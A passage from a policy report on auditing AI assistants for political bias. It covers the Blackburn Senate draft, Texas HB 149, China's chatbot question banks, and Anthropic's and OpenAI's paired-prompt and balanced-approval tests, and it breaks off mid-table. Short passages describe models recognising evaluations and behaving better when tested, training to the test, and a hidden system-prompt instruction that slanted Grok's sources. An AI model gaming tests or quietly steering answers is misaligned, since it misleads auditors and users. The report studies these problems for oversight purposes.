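This is true, but users would learn very little from it. Nearly every large developer could publish the same paragraph, so it would not help anyone choose between assistants. The person asking about rent control could not tell from it whether her answer was slanted, or towards whom. Many assistants already warn users that they make mistakes. If more than nine in ten people still do not check the answers, a second warning is unlikely to make much difference.

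It might not satisfy the FTC either. A notice would need to be blunter to dispel the idea that the system aims for the most accurate answer, and a developer who believes that balance and accuracy go together could not honestly write such a notice.

A specific notice would be more useful. If the system prompt requires the assistant to mention housing supply whenever rents come up, the app could display a notice beside any answer the instruction affects: "We told this assistant to include effects on housing supply." The user would then know what to discount, and an inspector could compare the notice with the prompt. Grok's users would have learned a good deal from the notice "We told this assistant to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk of spreading misinformation." xAI would probably have removed the instruction rather than display that notice, and deterring such instructions may be the main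 benefit of requiring disclosure.

This approach works only for instructions that the developer has written down and can connect to particular answers. Post-training changes a model through thousands of separate ratings, and no developer can say which of them led the model to put the tenants' point first. For post-training, the developer could only publish its instructions to raters and the results of its own tests. Few users would read them, but journalists and rival companies would, as they did with Grok's prompt.

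## Compulsory audits for political bias: a US Senate draft and China's question banks

A company can disclose a political lean only if it knows about it. The FTC's theory would not require companies to look for one, but a compulsory audit would. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has drafted a bill that requires yearly audits for political bias in some AI systems. China already sets pass marks for chatbots' answers on political subjects. Its rules aim for conformity with official values, not neutrality, but they show what a content duty looks like with numerical thresholds.

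### What the Blackburn draft would require

Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft on 18 March 2026. She had worked on it with the White House and was running for governor of Tennessee, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). The 291-page draft covers subjects from child safety to copyright. Title XVI would write the federal purchasing principles into statute, and Title VIII contains the audit requirement.

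The US Senate draft would require every provider of a "high-risk" AI system to undergo an independent audit each year and send a report to the FTC within 180 days, according to the law firm alert Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Providers would also have to give the relevant staff annual ethics training. Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026) says the auditors would look for viewpoint discrimination and discrimination based on political affiliation.

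*TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the official summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, mentions only discrimination by affiliation, not by viewpoint, and gives no test for deciding when discrimination has occurred. A hiring tool discriminates by affiliation if it marks down applicants whose CVs mention the Young Republicans, whereas an assistant discriminates by viewpoint if it writes op-eds against a stricter abortion law but refuses to write them in favour.

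*The AI backlash is going viral*, published by TheBlaze, a conservative outlet that likes the idea of the audits, complains that the bill leaves a loophole for the left because it does not define the biases it is meant to prevent. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but a statutory list of forbidden "woke ideas" would be viewpoint-based on its face, the kind of rule American courts are least likely to accept.

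The draft already has this kind of problem. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the audits under the heading "Protecting Conservatives" and gives their purpose as combating a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". As the law firms describe it, the duty would protect liberals too, but a company challenging it would still quote the stated purpose, because in *Moody* the Supreme Court refused to let Texas correct the mix of opinions on private platforms.

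### Whether the draft covers ordinary assistants

The audit duty probably doesn't cover an ordinary assistant most of the time. An outline that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in December 2025 defines a system as high-risk if it could seriously endanger people's health, safety, rights or economic security. Its examples are systems used in schools, hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. The CHRO Association's *Congress, DOL Move Forward on White House AI Plan*, written for human-resources executives, attributes the same definition to the bill.

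Software that ranks job applicants clearly meets this definition. A chatbot that someone uses at home to ask about rent control does not obviously meet it, although the word "rights" leaves room for argument, since a wrong answer about a registration deadline could keep a person from voting. The same assistant might become high-risk when an employer uses it to sort CVs. National Law Review noted before the March draft that the bill gave little guidance on classification, so companies would have to make these judgments themselves.

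This makes the duty a poor match for the complaint behind it. People who accuse AI of bias against conservative figures mostly mean chatbots' answers, while the definition seems to describe systems that mark exams or screen applicants. A legislature that wanted to audit assistants could name them in the law, or cover any product that answers political questions for more than a set number of users.

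### Penalties and prospects

Barnes & Thornburg list no penalty for a bad result in a bias audit, though they list heavy penalties for violating other parts of the draft, including at least $1 million a day for developers of advanced AI that skip a separate federal evaluation programme. A bad result could still hurt a company that had advertised its assistant as neutral, because the company's own audit would give the FTC initial evidence for a deception case.

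The draft also conflicts with the framework the White House proposed two days later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), that framework would have Congress prohibit the federal government from coercing technology providers to alter content for partisan reasons. An official who pressed a company to raise its audit score could easily break such a rule. The Cato Institute objects that the draft would restrict speech and is far more interventionist than the administration's earlier plans.

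The draft is unlikely to become law in this form. It was still a discussion draft in late April, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators expected no movement on three other AI bills. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that a measure on electricity costs was the only one Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections. The CHRO Association predicted that legislation based on the White House plan would have a "near zero" chance if Democrats won either chamber.

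### The political clause that Texas dropped

Texas considered a direct ban instead of an audit. Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas* reports that in March 2025 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, replaced an unpopular AI bill with one that barred AI systems from intentionally engaging in "political viewpoint discrimination". The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* defined this as intentionally limiting a person's ability to express herself, or to receive another person's expression, "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation".

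The wording resembles that of House Bill 20, the state's platform law, and would have been just as hard to apply to an argument that an assistant leaves out. The word "solely" would also have given companies an easy defence, because they could say they had refused an op-ed partly for its tone.

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Pluribus News that the Supreme Court had more or less rejected such provisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed most of the new bill but thought these provisions raised "red flags".

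The ban did not become law. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149 Legislative Priority* reports that the House committee's version dropped the provisions on political censorship. An amendment published by the Texas Legislature then replaced part of that version with a "constitutional protection" section, which forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's constitutional rights. The act took effect with that section on 1 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *TX HB149*.

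The replacement does almost nothing about slanted answers, because a private company does not violate the First Amendment by slanting its own assistant. A state agency might break the rule if it built a chatbot solely to silence its critics.

### China's question banks

Since 2023 China has required providers of public chatbots that can influence opinion to carry out a safety assessment and register with the authorities. The current national standard for that work is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as a "recommended" standard. But the standard's introduction says it supports registration, testing and evaluation, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to follow it.

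The standard lists 31 risks. It classes the first eight as content that violates "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine more concern discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or belief. The rest include copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

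Each provider builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month and draws samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90 per cent of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
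| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

Because of the third bank, a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The bank must include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. An American audit could include a similar check against blanket refusal. In China, though, the chatbot must answer questions about the political system and is penalised under the first bank if its answer harms the national image.

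The standard also covers training data. Before using a website or other source, the provider must check a sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that refers mainly to the listed risks. Providers may therefore have to reject a source because of its political content.

The pass marks are less exact than they look because they depend on vague categories. Two careful people could disagree about whether an answer on youth unemployment harms the national image. Each provider has to write its own procedures for recognising each risk, so the same model will score higher if those procedures are lenient. Even the duty of accuracy depends partly on prevailing opinion, because answers should conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

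Providers do much of the testing themselves. The standard applies to them directly and serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft that let companies assess themselves or hire a third party. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the organisations that drafted the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures while its companies compete fiercely.

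A single pass mark can also hide a serious failure. Suppose the 2,000 questions in the first bank include 50 on discrimination by belief, the minimum the standard allows, and the chatbot gives discriminatory answers to all 50 but acceptable answers to the rest. It scores 97.5 per cent and passes easily. An American audit with one overall score would have the same weakness. An assistant could refuse every request for an op-ed in favour of a stricter abortion law and still pass if only a small share of the questions concerned abortion.

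### One model, three auditors

China tells companies which subjects to test. The published accounts of Title VIII do not specify the subjects, and the choice could decide an audit's result. Suppose three auditors examine the same assistant. The first requests 500 op-eds for a stricter abortion law and 500 against, and counts refusals. The second does the same for rent control. The third is more concerned about unfairness to politicians, so it gives the assistant 500 statements by Republicans and 500 by Democrats and counts how many from each party the assistant calls false.

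| Auditor | Harm counted | Conservative side | Liberal side | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Refused op-eds on abortion | 60 | 20 | Biased against conservatives |
| Second | Refused op-eds on rent control | 15 | 17 | No bias |
| Third | Politicians' statements called false | 100 | 150 | Biased against liberals |

Every count is correct, and each auditor could defend its method. If the company may choose its auditor, it will hire the second. Politicians who want to attack the company will quote the first or the third, depending on their party.

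The first auditor found unequal treatment. Its requests differed only in the side they took, and the assistant refused one side three times as often as the other. A gap of 40 refusals in samples this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company might have an explanation, for example that requests favoring the stricter law more often asked for false medical claims. In that case, the requests did not match and the auditor should rewrite them.

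The third auditor found unequal outcomes, which may or may not come from unequal treatment. If independent fact-checkers had found that exactly those 100 Republican and 150 Democratic statements were false, then the assistant applied one standard to everyone and got every answer right. The gap came from the statements the auditor happened to collect. If only 100 of those 150 Democratic statements had been false, the assistant would have called 50 true ones false, and Democrats would have a legitimate complaint.

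Equal outcomes can mislead too. An assistant that called 100 statements false on each side would look fair in the table, even if 150 of the Democratic statements were false and it had missed at least 50 of them.

The same distinction matters for the hiring tools that the Blackburn draft more clearly covers. Suppose a tool recommends 40 of every 100 Democratic applicants and 30 of every 100 Republicans. An auditor could swap the party named on each CV and run the tool again. If the recommendations stayed the same, the gap had some cause other than the named party, such as a preference for people with degrees. The legislature would have to decide whether to call that gap discrimination, because testing cannot settle it.

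Blackburn, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as preventing discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation", which fits either meaning. The draft's supporters have a strong reason to read discrimination as unequal treatment. An endorsement that her office published praises the president's order for opposing "algorithmic discrimination" mandates that "force false outputs". If auditors failed any system with unequal outcomes, the draft would create the kind of mandate its supporters condemn, because the company in the example could pass only by calling some true Republican statements false or some false Democratic statements true.

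Texas's act bans AI developed "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. A yearly audit is poorly suited to that standard because test answers seldom show why a system behaves as it does. Unequal treatment is more practical to audit, since an auditor can demonstrate it without evidence of intent.

### Who should write the questions

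If the company writes the questions, it can avoid the subjects on which its model does badly. An independent auditor is better, but still has an incentive to be lenient if the company chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated. Assigning auditors by lot from an approved list would weaken that incentive.

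Somebody would have to approve the list, and giving that job to the FTC would create a different risk. An FTC controlled by one party could favour auditors who test the subjects that embarrass that party's opponents, and a later administration could do the reverse under the same statute.

A fairer method would be to let people on opposing sides of each subject submit questions. Campaigners for and against a stricter abortion law, for example, know which requests assistants tend to refuse. Each group would choose questions that make it look mistreated, so the auditor would have to turn every question into a matched pair before using it. Scoring such pairs also presents difficulties. Choosing which subjects to audit would remain a political decision, as it is in a voting questionnaire.

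The auditor can make that choice matter less by reporting each subject separately and giving no overall verdict. In the example, the company would learn more about what to fix from all three sets of results than from any one of them. They show that the assistant treats people who want a stricter abortion law worse than their opponents, treats both sides of the rent-control debate about equally, and seems to judge politicians' statements accurately.

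### Secret questions and training to the test

If a company knows the questions in advance, it can train its model on them. The Chinese standard suggests a similar practice, in which the provider improves the model using a bank of questions that draw out risky answers, then tests it again. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but a poor way to find out how a model treats questions it has not seen. A model might give clean answers to 97 per cent of the familiar questions but only 86 per cent of new ones, so it would pass China's 90 per cent mark on the first set and fail on the second.

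Keeping the questions secret prevents this but makes the auditor harder to trust, because neither a company accused of bias nor anyone else could show that the questions were slanted. A duty to explain adverse findings, like the one in GSA's June draft, would help a little.

The questions are also hard to keep secret, because an auditor has to send them to the company's servers, and the company then has a copy in its logs. An auditor could make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts, but it would still need new questions each year.

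The best arrangement is probably to announce the subjects and scoring rules beforehand, keep the exact questions secret until the test is over, and then publish them with the answers. Companies could prepare for the subject of abortion, which is the purpose of the law, without memorising particular requests. Publication would let critics check the questions, and the auditor would lose very little by it because the company would already have them.

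A yearly test also leaves long gaps. An audit in January 2025 would have missed the changes that xAI made to Grok's instructions later that year. The Chinese standard, by contrast, requires providers to arrange a new assessment after each important model update. A bias law could also require a new test, perhaps a shorter one, after changes to the system prompt.

### What the public would see

According to published summaries, the Blackburn draft would send the audit reports to the FTC, and the summaries mention no duty to publish them. If the reports stayed there, users would learn nothing from them about the assistants they use. Nobody outside the agency could tell whether it was pursuing one company over a small gap while ignoring a larger gap at a company it favored. The Chinese standard also does not require providers to publish their scores, although its transparency section requires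 them to tell users about a service's limitations and the models behind it.

Publishing the questions, the answers and the auditor's marks would let anyone redo the count. It would not expose private conversations, because the auditor writes all the requests. A newspaper that distrusted the third auditor's verdict could look up the 150 Democratic statements and check how many were false.

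## Testing whether opposed requests get equal treatment

An auditor can look for unequal treatment by sending an assistant paired prompts, which differ only in the political side they take. Anthropic published a large automated test of this kind in November 2025, a month after OpenAI published its own test of political bias. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration was then intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Both companies had a commercial reason to look neutral, and each evaluated its own models with a test it had designed.

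### How Anthropic scores a pair

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering nine types of task on each of 150 topics in American politics. The tasks include arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story with a political point and evaluating the evidence for a claim. The assistant answers each prompt once. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges the answers and gives three scores.

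To assess even-handedness, the judge decides whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they are similarly helpful. The criteria in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* depend on the task. The judge compares arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality and craft, and explanations on thoroughness, clarity and accuracy.

The judge rates each answer's hedging, which Anthropic calls "opposing perspectives", from 1 (a direct argument without caveats) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to find). The refusal scale runs from full compliance with the request to declining without offering anything else. An answer full of warnings can still count as full compliance.

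A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so Anthropic can use these probabilities to measure the judge's confidence. Anthropic counts a pair as even-handed if the judge assigned "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 0.5. For hedging and refusal, Anthropic adds the probabilities of ratings 4 and 5 for each answer, then averages the two totals.

Suppose one user asks for an op-ed in favour of a stricter abortion law and another asks for one against it. The assistant writes both. The op-ed in favour is competent but keeps conceding points to the other side, while the op-ed against opens with a vivid story and concedes almost nothing. These scores are invented:

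| Probability given by the judge | Op-ed in favour | Op-ed against |
|---|---|---|
| This op-ed is the better one | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Hedging rated 4 or 5 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Refusal rated 4 or 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The remaining 0.55 in the first row goes to "similarly helpful", so the pair passes, even though the judge was much more likely to prefer the op-ed against the law than the one in favour. The average for hedging is 0.34, the same as if the assistant had hedged both op-eds moderately. The refusal score is low because both users got an op-ed.

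An inspector would learn more from the difference in hedging (0.48) than from the average. A single pair could differ by chance, but if the op-eds in favour were more heavily hedged in most of a hundred pairs, supporters of the stricter law would be getting worse service.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated 97 per cent of pairs even-handedly, Grok 4 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 per cent. Anthropic regarded these four as similar. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Meta's Llama 4 66 per cent. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for Opus 4.1 and almost none for Grok 4. The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without system prompts and the others with them.

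Newer models have replaced all of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported an even-handedness score of 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent. Most of the improvement in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of something. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

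In October 2026 Anthropic announced a 99 per cent even-handedness score for its three 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The outlet, which is largely automated, found no details of how many pairs of opposed requests or which judge Anthropic had used. It ran its own test of 36 pairs, in which a judge from another company rated two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. It found stronger signs of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The results are encouraging for Claude but are weak evidence, since a model that treated one pair in twenty unequally would still pass all 36 about one time in six.

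As with China's pass marks, a score near 100 can hide failure on a whole subject. An assistant could fail all nine pairs on one topic and still score 99.3 per cent. A score of 98.3 per cent means about 23 pairs failed, but it is the same whether all 23 favour Democrats or the failures split evenly, so a regulator would also need to know which side did better in each failed pair.

### OpenAI's test

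OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly slanted one from each side and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged conservative question complains that the country is "being invaded", and the charged liberal one refers to "racist border militarization". GPT-5 thinking judged the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, after looking for five faults:

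- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, the worst of which scored 0.138. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones.

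That last finding is hard to interpret because the questions are not mirror images. The charged liberal questions may have had more effect because of their politics or because they were more provocative. The test is better at detecting whether an assistant flatters angry users than whether it gives one side worse help. A mild, polite answer may contain none of the five faults and still be much less useful than the answer the other side would get.

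OpenAI also applied its method to real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of the responses in that total had nothing to do with politics. If 5 per cent were political, up to one in 500 political responses could have shown signs of bias, which is still a low rate but twenty times the published one. The test also left out web search, so it could not detect a slanted choice of sources.

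### The rules behind the tests

Each company tests its models against its own idea of good behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms and represent several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. On request, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. OpenAI bases its test on "Seeking the Truth Together", a principle in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The principle makes objectivity the default and leaves the user in control.

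Both sets of rules allow opposing op-eds on abortion. But Anthropic has also trained models on a written trait that rules out rhetoric for "political ads or propaganda" or rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views. A model that took this literally might refuse to write either op-ed. It would pass a test of even-handedness, because equal refusals count as equal treatment, but do badly on a measure of refusals.

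A company can revise its rules whenever it likes, and Anthropic says it often revises these traits. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) calls true political neutrality impossible and describes eight techniques for approximating it. If a law accepted each company's own test, each company could choose the approximation it found easiest.

Anthropic's rules also apply only to its own platforms, so a high score for Claude.ai proves little about a newspaper's chatbot that runs on the same model.

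### What changes with the language

Anthropic's test mainly covered American politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's scoring method on 11 models in 16 languages. They requested texts for and against positions on 14 topics, including immigration, healthcare and religion, and had Gemini 3 Flash judge 12,318 pairs.

The judge found unequal treatment in 14.5 per cent of pairs. In those pairs, the assistant gave better help to the side in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side against. Results were worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where the assistant was even-handed in only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs.

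The researchers also checked refusals by hand and found 554 for requests to argue against a position and 194 for requests to argue in favour. The hedging gap in the table below is the average rating for texts against a position minus the average for texts in favour, on the five-point scale.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refused to argue in favour | Refused to argue against | Hedging gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
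| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 98.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 89.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.7% | 107 | 256 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.2% | 12 | 27 | 0.37 |
| Qwen-Plus | 78.2% | 7 | 90 | 0.60 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 69.2% | 3 | 29 | 0.88 |

Across all 11 models, the hedging gap averaged 0.43 and the gap in refusal ratings averaged 0.11. Grok 4 Fast refused only once but still hedged more on one side, so an inspector who counted only refusals would have missed the difference.

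These gaps cannot be read directly as left-right differences, because the side in favour supported "gender policies" on one topic and "defense operations" on another. Some requests were also lopsided. The researchers' templates could produce a request for a report opposing gender equality, which is more extreme than opposing a particular gender policy. Some of the unequal treatment may therefore come from how the researchers built the pairs.

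In all 16 languages, the models hedged texts against a position more than texts in favour of it. The gap ranged from 0.18 to 0.71 points. It was largest in English and German, at about 1.6 times the average, and smallest in Swahili and Japanese.

Amayuelas and colleagues also measured where "neutral" answers fell between the two sides. They asked each model to write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on the same topic in the same language. They trained a simple statistical classifier to tell the model's supporting texts from its opposing ones, then used it to place the neutral texts between them. Language accounted for 62 per cent of the systematic variation in that position, and the choice of model for 12 per cent.

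No language leaned the same way on every topic. Neutral Arabic texts about democracy fell closer to the side in favour than neutral Japanese ones, but the order reversed for AI regulation. A developer therefore can't correct the problem by adding a fixed adjustment for each language.

The finding calls for some caution because this systematic variation made up only 12 per cent of the total. The rest came mostly from how the researchers worded individual requests. They also used a single set of translations, written by one AI model. Even replacing a word with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved the neutral texts more on average than changing the model did.

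A country with several official languages should still test in all of them. Gardner found that assistants failed to answer voting questions more often in Spanish than in English, which is another reason to do so.

### Whether to trust an AI judge

Judging thousands of pairs by hand would be slow and expensive, so both companies used AI as the judge. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave the same pairs to Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini rated 85.9 per cent of them even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2 per cent even-handed. The researchers examined 12 of the disputed pairs and agreed with Gemini on 11.

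In several of those pairs, the assistant produced a text for each side but did not really do what one of the users asked. For example, it listed the requested arguments and then rebutted every one. GPT-5.4 mini treated this as equal help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as judge, also sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

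The instructions may encourage this mistake. In the version that Amayuelas and colleagues used, the judge must consider the quality of both answers, but the final options cover only whether the assistant was more willing to help one side. A judge could reasonably conclude that two op-eds of very different quality show equal willingness.

A third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the other judges did. It also seemed to apply the refusal scale backwards. A regulator should therefore not let a company's own model be the only judge, although Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini showed little sign of favouring their own answers.

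Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85 per cent of the time. But roughly 90 per cent of pairs across the six models passed, so a judge that passed every pair without reading it would have agreed nearly as often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

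Two AI judges can also agree because they share a bias. If both learned from text that argues more fluently against abortion restrictions than for them, both may find the op-ed against restrictions more persuasive. They would then fail a pair of equally good op-eds and pass a pair in which the op-ed for the stricter law was better. Adding more AI judges would not fix this if they had all learned from similar text, but ratings by people on both sides might reveal the bias.

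### Pairs that are not mirror images

The abortion op-eds suit the test because the disagreement is largely about values. The test would work badly for a pair of requests to argue that humans are warming the climate and that they are not. An honest assistant could find much stronger evidence for the first claim, so the judge should prefer that answer, and the assistant would fail for being accurate. It could pass by weakening the first argument or inventing evidence for the second.

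The judge's criteria do little to guard against invented evidence. They list accuracy for explanations but not for arguments, where the judge looks for specific statistics, examples and expert testimony. An op-ed with a convincing but fabricated figure might score well.

The people who write the pairs can avoid much of this by testing policies, such as a carbon tax, instead of settled facts, but they then have to decide what is settled, as Ofcom does. The evidence for and against a policy may also be unequal, as it might be for rent control, and a law that required a perfect score would penalise an assistant for reporting that difference.

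Two requests may also be too few. Besides adopting or rejecting rent control, a city could give tenants housing vouchers, build public housing or loosen its planning rules. An assistant might help the two main camps equally well but give a weak answer to someone who wants the city to build. Comparing every pair of positions takes six comparisons for four positions and 105 for the fifteen parties in the Dutch chatbot test. Rating each answer separately and comparing the ratings would take less work, but the judge would no longer see two answers side by side.

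### Test prompts and real conversations

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, 5.75 per cent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for.

A test that mostly requests arguments and essays gives little idea of how an assistant handles requests for voting information or for help deciding how to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that political use rose as the vote approached, and that about 10 per cent of US conversations touched on politics on Election Day. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures.

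Both tests also stop after one answer. Timoneda used simulated users who revealed their politics and pressed for a direct opinion, and found differences that a single prompt would have missed.

OpenAI's sample of real traffic is more realistic, but it lacks matching requests because users rarely ask for both sides. An auditor could combine the two methods by taking requests that users had agreed to share and rewriting each one for the opposite side. For example, a request for help understanding the case for a local tax increase would be paired with a request about the case against it.

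A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and should be considered alongside evidence that models notice when they are being evaluated. The warning is about safety tests, but it applies here too. Anthropic's prompts are also public, so a model may have learned them from the web even if its developer did not train it to pass the test.

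Recognizing a test prompt would give a model only limited help, because it sees one prompt of each pair at a time and cannot compare its answer with the one it gives the other side. But it could answer more carefully whenever a prompt looked like a test. An auditor could check for this by comparing scores on the published pairs with scores on new pairs worded like ordinary messages.

### Which duties the test could support

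Paired prompts would provide the best evidence that an assistant had broken a no-refusal rule, like one Texas's platform law might inspire, because the refusals themselves show the violation. An auditor could use the same results under a duty to check for viewpoint discrimination, like the one in the Blackburn draft. Unequal quality between answers is harder to prove, so a regulator should have people review the pairs before imposing a penalty.

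The test, which the federal memorandum already mentions, also suits government purchasing. A poor result would not prove intent, but running the pairs with and without the system prompt would help locate the source of the unequal treatment. If it appeared only with the prompt, an inspector would know to examine the prompt's instructions.

In a deception case, a poor test result could contradict a specific promise to help both sides equally, but the FTC's theory of hidden steering would also require evidence of intent.

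Paired prompts would not help enforce a duty to treat users equally, because they vary the request and not the user. They would be even less useful for enforcing the German rule on news sources, because an assistant could write two equally good op-eds on the immigration bill while citing the same three newspapers in both.

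## Testing whether people who disagree both approve of an answer

Balanced approval tests a single answer, whereas paired prompts compare two answers written for opposing sides. The answer counts as neutral if people on both sides approve of it to a similar degree. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) modelled the idea on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which tells editors to describe a dispute so that all the major participants can agree that the article presents their views accurately.

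Stray rejected a simpler definition, under which a neutral assistant never changes anyone's mind, because such an assistant would have to hide any good argument that might persuade the user.

### The definition and an example

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formula. For a possible answer y, let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval it gets from each side, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula selects an answer in two steps.

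1. Discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The remaining answers form the "Pareto frontier", P.
2. From P, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

y* = the answer in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The researchers call this the answer with "maximum equal approval". Suppose an assistant could answer "Should my city adopt rent control?" in five ways, with these invented scores:

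| Answer | Supporters of rent control | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for rent control | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Argues against it | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gives both cases, with more space for tenants | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Gives both cases equal space | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Says that the issue is complex, and little else | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The vague answer has the smallest gap because both sides dislike it equally. But the first step discards it, since both sides approve more of each of the other four answers. The answer that gives both cases equal space then wins.

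This safeguard works only if somebody has tested a better answer. Suppose a company tested only the vague answer and two polemics, each of which scored 0.35 with the side it attacked. Neither polemic would beat the vague answer on both sides, so the vague answer would pass the first step and win the second. A regulator would therefore need a good set of rival answers or a minimum level of approval.

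### What the 2026 study found

Stray and his co-authors chose 20 American policy disputes that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each, they adapted a question from established opinion polls to divide people into two sides. They took ten prompts per issue from Reddit and lightly edited them. The prompts ranged from neutral questions to angry ones from either side.

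Five models answered all 200 prompts in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs. The answers were about 150 words long.

The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model wrote it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", giving 208,152 ratings in total. The table shows average approval, where 0.75 corresponds to "agree". An answer won an issue if it had the smallest gap among the answers on the frontier.

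| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
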